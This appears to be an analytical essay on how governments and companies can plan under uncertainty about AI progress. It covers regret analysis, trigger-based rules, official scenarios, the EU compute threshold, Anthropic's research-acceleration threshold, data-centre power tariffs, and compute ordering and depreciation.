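| Progress stalls | never | 42 | 0 | 6 |
| Progress slows | month 40 | 42 | 30 | 26 |
| Progress continues | month 20 | 62 | 110 | 62 |
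| Progress accelerates | month 12 | 102 | 150 | 102 |

The largest regret is 42 for the full rule (if progress stalls), 48 for waiting (if it continues or accelerates) and 6 for preparing. If progress can only stall or continue, waiting beats the full rule when the chance of a stall is above 53%, and beats preparing when it is above 89%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 20% or 60% can still agree to prepare.

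A real study would also vary the costs, over thousands of combinations. If a month without the rule cost no more than a month with it, all three options would cost the same when progress continues, and there would be little reason to hurry. The ministry would also need to look for ways to speed up its preparations. If progress continues, the horizon will be six months away from reaching 2,000 hours in about month 14, before the preparations are complete. Cutting the preparations from 18 months to 14 would put the rule in force on time.

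### Pathways and triggers

Preparing and then triggering is a simple case of an adaptive pathway, a method developed largely by water engineers. They plan a sequence of measures and work out the conditions under which each will stop being adequate. They then count back from when they expect those conditions, by the lead time of the next measure, to find the latest date for a decision. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses this method. The Environment Agency expects to need an upgraded or new Thames Barrier by about 2070, so it plans to choose one by 2040. Meanwhile it monitors sea level and other indicators. In 2023 it moved the date for raising the river defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

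Sea level rises slowly enough that planners can wait decades between decisions. An AI ministry that reviewed its indicators once a year could find that the time horizon of AI systems had grown tenfold since the last review. It would have to check them at least every quarter and have its next step ready.

The step should depend on a trigger, an observable event agreed beforehand that sets off a prepared action. For a six-month activation period and the current doubling time, the formula gives a trigger of about 630 hours. But a measured horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which shifts the trigger's date by 3.6 months. Setting the trigger at 315 hours would allow for that error, but the ministry would then activate the rule unnecessarily if growth stopped between 315 and 2,000 hours.

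Delay is the main danger. If progress continues and officials spend six months arguing over whether the trigger has been met, the cost of the third option rises from 62 to 86. If they argue for a year, it reaches 110, the same cost as for a ministry that had waited.

Preparation also makes new evidence more useful. In the previous section's worked example, the chance of a plateau falls from 29% to 1% if the horizon reaches 320 hours on schedule, about 11 months from now. The 2,000-hour level would then be a little over nine months away. That is enough time for a ministry that needs only six months to finish the rule, but far too little for one starting a 24-month process.

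### Official scenarios without probabilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published the best-known official set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad futures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four and gives a historical parallel for each.

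| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | do tasks of some hours, with much human support | speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | do well-scoped tasks of hours or days | antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | do many professional tasks of about a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

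Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the four scenarios. They judge the evidence too weak to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, also gives no likelihoods. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, but these counts are not probabilities. For the original 2023 set, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 futures. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The new set keeps the method and adds a sixth uncertainty, job losses. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them.

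The British set has no scenario in which progress stops. The office expects capabilities to keep increasing, and argues that even after a sharp slowdown, companies would find better ways to build AI into products. A department that used only these scenarios would not test its plans against a full plateau, which the OECD considers plausible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no odds for the four scenarios either, but it cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of progress, from 2018 to 2024, could be compressed into two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure matters less to a ministry than what would change it. Their estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, so that milestone could serve as a trigger.

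A document meant for every ministry can reasonably leave out probabilities, since any number would soon be out of date and would probably draw more attention than the scenarios. But a minister with a limited budget can't prepare equally for every scenario. Break-even figures like the 53% and 89% above show the minister which disagreements about probability affect the decision.

Scenarios also become outdated quickly. The OECD analysis used information up to October 2025. By November 2026, METR's best estimate of the time horizon on well-defined technical tasks was a working week, about what the OECD expected in 2030 if progress slowed. The Safety Report extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, but that horizon had already reached three hours in April 2026. A plateau is still possible, though on these tasks it would now begin from a higher level. A horizon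 measured on technical tasks provides little information about memory, social interaction and physical work, which the OECD scenarios also cover.

The Safety Report warns policymakers against both underestimating rapid progress and overreacting to advances that never become useful, and it calls contingency planning essential. It doesn't recommend particular policies, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page notes, so governments have to design their own.

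### A fixed threshold for computing power

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The compute threshold is hard to dispute, and it is one of the few triggers that can work before a model is trained, because developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will take.

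The weakness of a fixed threshold is that the same amount of computing power produces more capable models every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that language models need about three times less computing power each year to reach a given performance, though the data are consistent with anything from two to six times. At threefold a year, abilities that took $10^{25}$ operations when the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 took about 13 times less computing power by December 2026, with a full range of 5 to 65 times less. Models well below the threshold can therefore be as capable as those it was meant to cover. The largest training runs have also moved far above it, and Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold amount.

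The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that avoids renegotiating the whole Act, though the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

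Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends partly on headroom. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year and ability rises with them, the Commission would have to raise the threshold to single out those models. If ability levels off while efficiency keeps improving, smaller developers will reach the same level with less computing power, and the Commission would have to lower the threshold. A fixed threshold is right only if these changes balance or progress stops. But if the Commission cares about dangerous abilities in absolute terms, it should lower the threshold even while the best models keep improving.

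### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated research is closer to the danger that worries regulators, but much harder to observe. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects.

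Allowing expectations is sensible because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. A ministry has to count back from its lead time for the same reason. In its filing of November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.

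The measurements could not have settled the matter, because METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2. A cautious trigger that acts once the upper end of the interval passes 2 would already have fired, while a strict one that waits for the lower end to pass 2 would not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. A regulator that wants to act in time should decide in advance how to treat such an interval.

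Readers could at first take "doubled" to mean either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled productivity of researchers, so Anthropic changed the wording in April 2026 and confirmed that it meant capabilities. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes roughly ten times the research labour, so a trigger tied to productivity would have fired much earlier. Anthropic's policy page lists five versions of the policy issued between February and July 2026. Frequent revision helps a company learn, but someone other than the regulated company needs to approve changes to a public trigger.

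In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended indicators that give earlier warning.

It is also unclear what happens once the trigger is met. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and expand its safety testing. It does not commit to following its more demanding industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. The company was still evaluating the implications after it announced that it had met the threshold. A ministry could learn from this and specify the action in the rule when it sets the trigger.

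### Making data centres pay for reserved power

Electricity regulators have found a tool that doesn't require forecasting AI ability. A utility that builds lines for a data centre recovers the cost over decades, and if the site uses little power, other customers may have to pay. Washington State's public utilities faced a similar problem after they began building five nuclear reactors in the 1970s, expecting demand to grow quickly. Demand grew much more slowly, they completed only one reactor, and in 1983 their joint agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

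In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a special tariff for new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts and are served by AEP Ohio, the utility for much of the state. For up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up, they must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they pull out. If a company reserves 500 megawatts but uses only 200 because AI slows down, it still pays for 425. If AI keeps growing and the company uses the capacity it reserved, the minimum payment makes no difference.

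The tariff moves the risk of a wrong forecast to the companies that know most about their own plans. It also gives the utility better information, because a company has less reason to request power it may not need. After the regulator approved the tariff, requests from data centres fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

The public still bears some risk. Power lines last much longer than 12 years, and a company that goes bankrupt may not pay. AEP Ohio doesn't own the power stations that supply its customers, so the tariff mainly covers the grid. If investors build too many power stations for AI, or too few, the tariff offers other customers little protection.

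### Resilience, restraint or waiting

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient to harm, for example through better cyber defence, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Many of these measures would help however far or fast AI advances. The Government Office for Science similarly expects that AI-enabled cyberattacks and misuse of AI in science could do serious harm even without dramatic improvements in AI's abilities.

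Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that resilience should be the main approach, and that restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their claim requires that AI spreads through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that headroom is small in some tasks that matter for control, but not that AI ability in general has a low ceiling. They doubt, for instance, that AI will greatly outperform trained people at persuading others or predicting world events. If AI research accelerated sharply inside one company, neither slow adoption elsewhere nor better incident reporting would give a government much time to respond.

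Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantial slowdown. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, don't think companies are on track to make such a system safe, and fear that China could steal the method for training it. Their argument depends on the ceiling being well above the best human researchers and on AI improving fast enough to use that headroom soon. If the ceiling is much lower, a pause would prevent little danger and give up less progress, but people would still wait longer for whatever benefits remained.

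Restraint can also add lead time. In the ministry's example, slowing growth by about 15% would push the 2,000-hour level from month 20 to month 24, when the rule takes effect. If progress accelerated and would otherwise reach that level in month 12, growth would have to slow by half.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed a middle course between pausing AI development and continuing as usual. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but supports legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research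 into more capable ones. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the company is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and demands a full stop. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less than the four more months the ministry needs. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

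In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether an industry should set its own speed limit, especially when the company proposing the limit is ahead. This objection applies however much headroom remains. It supports giving the decision to a public body, though that body will need its own evidence and staff before it can decide.

Some people would rather wait for better evidence. They can point to doubts about whether benchmark gains carry over to real work, the wide interval around METR's estimate, and the risk of basing rules on methods that may soon be obsolete. The Safety Report lists large gaps in what researchers know, including how far automated research can speed up progress. Waiting a year does the ministry no harm if AI is close to its ceiling, or if the 2,000-hour level is at least 36 months away. The level is that far away only if the doubling time is 6.4 months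 or more. METR's original trend, with a doubling time of seven months, was slow enough, but the current doubling time of 3.6 months is much too short.

Waiting is also more useful if the government collects evidence in the meantime. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the material that METR could not publish. A subpoena would be useful however much headroom remains, and it wouldn't commit Congress to any particular rule.

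In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and offers a test that applies to all three positions. A plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. Resilience alone does poorly on the first part, and an emergency pause with no plan for what follows does poorly on the second. To pass both, the ministry would need to start the enabling law now and attach an expiry date to any emergency limit, so that legislators must re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

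## Planning in industry

A data centre takes one to two years to build, so AI companies have to order computing capacity long before they know how much customers will pay for. By the time the data centre opens, customers may want ten times as much capacity as they use today if AI keeps improving, or little more than they use now if progress stops. Planning for the wrong outcome can bankrupt a company, whereas a ministry would waste only part of its budget.

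### How much capacity to order

Suppose a company can place only one order for capacity, at a cost of 1 per unit. Over its life, a unit earns 3 if customers use it and 0.2 if it stands mostly idle. Demand will be 100 units if AI plateaus and 1,000 if growth continues.

With 1,000 units, the company makes 2,000 if growth continues. After a plateau, 100 units earn 300 and the other 900 earn 180, so it loses 520. With 100 units, it makes 200 either way. If $p$ is the chance of a plateau, the two orders are equally good when

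$$2000(1-p) - 520p = 200$$

which gives $p \approx 71\%$. Below that, 1,000 is the better order, and above it, 100.

Each unit after the first 100 has the same expected profit, $2 - 2.8p$, so the company should buy either all of the other 900 or none. The best order drops from 1,000 to 100 when the chance of a plateau, $p$, passes about 71%. A manager who puts that chance at 10% should therefore place the same order as one who puts it at 70%, but a manager who puts it at 73% should order only 100 units.

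Limited capital caps how much a company can order, however unlikely it thinks a plateau is. After a plateau, an order of $Q$ units (at least 100) yields a profit of $280 - 0.8Q$, so a company that could not survive a loss of more than 300 can order at most 725 units.

If demand could take many values instead of two, the company should keep adding units until the chance that the last one sits idle reaches 71%, which means ordering enough to meet demand at the 71st percentile of its forecast.

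### The value of ordering later

Now suppose the company can order 100 units today and top up once demand is clear. Late units cost 1.5 each, and the company loses no revenue by waiting. Ordering early saves 0.5 on each unit that it turns out to need and loses 0.8 on each that it doesn't. Buying all 1,000 now is therefore best only if

$$0.5(1-p) > 0.8p$$

or when the chance of a plateau is below about 38%. What a used unit earns has dropped out of the calculation. As long as late units are still profitable, a company can decide when to buy without knowing how profitable AI will be.

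| Chance of a plateau | Buy 1,000 now | Buy 100 only | Buy 100, top up if needed | Value of the top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,496 | 200 | 1,280 | 0 |
| 50% | 740 | 200 | 875 | 135 |
| 70% | 236 | 200 | 605 | 369 |
| 90% | −268 | 200 | 335 | 135 |

Economists call the top-up a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. It is worth most near 71%, where a company that could order only once would find the choice hardest. At 50%, the company would benefit from buying a guaranteed right to the 900 extra units at any price up to 135, or 0.15 per unit.

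Waiting is less attractive if it costs revenue. If a late unit misses a sixth of its earnings (one year of a six-year life), buying everything now is best as long as the chance of a plateau is no more than 56%. If a late unit misses half its earnings, it makes no profit and the threshold returns to 71%.

A company can also pay for buildings and power first and chips later. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google's finance team as saying that about 35% of the company's technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres and 65% on servers and networking equipment. If the same split applied here, the company could pay 0.35 now for each of the extra 900 units and 0.65 later if demand appeared. At a 50% chance of a plateau, its expected profit would be about 943, more than under any plan in the table, even if the empty buildings were worth nothing. This assumes that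 the company could buy the chips later without delay and at the normal price.

Anthropic follows a similar plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures data centre space early and delays chip orders "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The plan reduces the risk but does not remove it. Some of the power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

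### Being wrong by a year

In February 2026, Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why Anthropic was not ordering far more computing power, although he expected AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. He said a company that ordered computing power on the assumption that this would happen in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it happened a year later.

Rapid revenue growth makes it risky to order computing power in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue had been rising about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, but growth of fivefold a year would bring it to $250 billion, a quarter of the revenue the company had planned for when ordering computing power. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing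 power.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If sustained for a year, 47% quarterly growth would multiply revenue by 4.6, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei had described as ruinous for a company that had placed its orders expecting tenfold growth.

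Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could meet its obligations if demand fell short, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is far more cautious than the example, where the best order is at the 71st percentile without a top-up and the 38th with one. Ordering at the 10th percentile would maximise expected profit only if the premium for late capacity were a ninth of the loss on an idle unit. The risk of bankruptcy better explains this much caution.

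Because of this caution, demand exceeded the capacity that Anthropic had ordered in advance. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. It lost $567 million from operations that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term purchases and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term capacity. If the premium were 50%, as in the example, it would account for about $1.7 billion of the spending, and Anthropic would have made a profit without it.

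### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors about the risks of securing too little computing power and of committing to too much. It lists failing to secure enough as a significant risk (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also says that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

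By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The commitments run until 2045, but $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would not cover those payments if revenue stopped growing now.

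Anthropic's spending commitments for the next year are less alarming. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the company's revenue for the four quarters to September 2027 would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if the third quarter's pace continues. Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion over the same period, which is 87% of the lower figure and 37% of the higher one.

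In the November 2 version of the prospectus, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24% of the total at that time, depended on conditions or came with termination rights. But Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027, so ending these commitments would save it little in a slump next year. Many of the conditions also concern the supplier, such as whether it can raise money or obtain permits. If a contract lapses because the supplier runs out of credit, Anthropic has not chosen to end it and could lose the capacity just when customers want it.

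The same problem arises in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out part of its data centres. Under the agreements of May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison 2026). The notice period protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX leave if chips become scarce enough that it can charge another customer more, or if it wants them for its own models.

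Amodei points out that researchers can use computing power that customers don't buy. In a simplified model he described to Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half trains new models, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, profit falls but research gets more computing power, and the reverse happens if demand is higher. Ordering too much computing power is therefore less wasteful while AI is still improving. But after a plateau, extra computing power for research would be worth much less, because it would no longer produce models that customers will pay more for.

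Prices might also fall after a plateau. Patel argued that a company can charge a high margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so profits depend on continued progress. Amodei replied that high entry costs would limit the industry to three or four companies with rather different models, much as in cloud computing, and that margins would last. If Patel is right, and a used unit in the example earned only 1.2 instead of 3 after a plateau, the loss on an order of 1,000 would grow from 520 to 700.

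### How fast to write off chips

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life rather than counting it all against profit in the year they buy it. Accountants call this depreciation. Google said that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and its data centres between seven and 40.

The choice of depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. Google spent $51.4 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter, including roughly $33 billion on servers and networking. Spreading that $33 billion over six years adds about $5.6 billion a year to costs, while spreading it over three years adds about $11 billion. If AI reached a plateau after two years and the equipment became worthless, a company using six years would have to write off two thirds of the cost at once, compared with one third for a company using three years.

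A chip can work for six years but lose most of its value sooner. Performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, so after three years a new chip does 3.3 times as much work for the same price. If rents for old chips fall to match, a chip earns 77% of its six-year rental income in the first three years, but spreading its cost evenly over six years assigns only half the cost to that period. This makes profits look too high in the early years and too low later.

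Old chips keep their value better during a shortage, because customers will rent whatever they can get. If AI demand plateaued, old chips would lose that advantage, and owners would probably switch off the oldest and least efficient ones first. If chip technology plateaued, old chips would keep their value and stay in use longer, because nothing much better would replace them. Managers therefore need separate forecasts for AI demand and chip technology.

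### Overbuilding or shortage

The four largest buyers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. All four have said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely.

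One argument that this is overbuilding is that the four companies had only $62 billion in cash left after capital spending over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a similar and widening gap across the five biggest technology firms.

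The companies also depend heavily on one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and buy its products. A single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. If demand for Anthropic's models fell short, its suppliers would lose revenue and the value of their investments at the same time. The smaller firms that borrow to build data centres would be even more exposed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with firms that rely on AI data centres for their revenue, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely cut those firms off.

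A single quarter of slower growth at Anthropic is very weak evidence for the same view. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by $6.8 billion in the second, the first time on record that it had added fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Someone who fitted a logistic curve could take this for the inflection point and conclude that revenue had less than one doubling left. But price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the increase, and a shortage of computing power may have limited how much Anthropic could sell.

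The best evidence that demand still exceeds supply is that customers pay a premium for short-term capacity, which they would not do if capacity were idle elsewhere. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong cloud growth, according to *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026).

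Delays are expensive for the same reason. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* describes Anthropic pressing its partners to finish sooner because each server "could be wildly profitable". Parekh puts the gain at $1.3 billion for each month capacity arrives early. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and will have 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027, and more than 15 by 2028. Capacity would grow about 3.6-fold in the first year but only 1.6-fold in the last, so the plan is not based on demand continuing to grow tenfold a year.

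Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. The 2026 shortage shows that companies ordered too little in 2024 and 2025, but it is weak evidence about whether they have ordered too much for 2028. A fall in the short-term premium would be a good trigger for cutting orders, because the premium should shrink as supply catches up, probably before companies start to report idle data centres.

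### What adopting firms can count on

A firm can benefit from existing AI models without forecasting progress. It can go ahead with any project that would pay for itself even if no better model ever came out. Any other project is a bet on headroom, and the firm should limit how much it spends on it before the better model exists.

Large gains from today's models can shrink before they reach a finished product. Cotra estimated that Anthropic needed roughly ten times the research labour to double its pace of progress. A firm that uses AI to write software can run into the same problem, because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose, for illustration, that coding makes up 40% of that work, and that AI makes coding three times as fast and changes nothing else. Releases then speed up by a factor of

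$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/3} \approx 1.36$$

Even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 67%. But if the firm kept today's models and halved the time spent on everything else, such as review, testing and deciding what to build, it would release 2.3 times as much as before AI. Such a firm would gain more from reorganising its work than from waiting for a better model, and that gain doesn't depend on further AI progress.

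Whether to build or buy depends on what the firm would be building. Clean data, good tests and a record of how well AI does on the firm's own tasks stay useful with any model. Software that works around one model's weaknesses may be worthless within months if progress continues, so it should pay for itself quickly. Buying on a short contract lets the firm switch later. Anthropic now offers large customers lower prices for multi-year deals with a minimum spend they can't cancel, which passes some of its demand risk to them. A customer can reasonably commit to the amount that today's models already justify and pay the higher price for anything beyond it.

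Unlike chips, skilled people become more valuable if AI progress plateaus. Suppose training a new engineer now costs 1, and hiring an experienced one later costs 2.5 in a market where many firms have stopped training. If AI takes over the work, the firm needs neither. Training now is cheaper on average if the firm has more than a 40% chance of still needing the engineer. These costs are invented, but a firm can substitute its own.

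A firm should estimate the probability that AI will take over each job separately. AI may well take over routine programming before a trainee qualifies, but models still do poorly at work that calls for judgment, and nobody has shown how fast they are improving at it. A firm that expects to need experienced people for that work has to keep training some beginners, perhaps on different tasks than before. It can take on fewer beginners each year but keep the staff who know how to train them, so that it can expand again if progress stalls.
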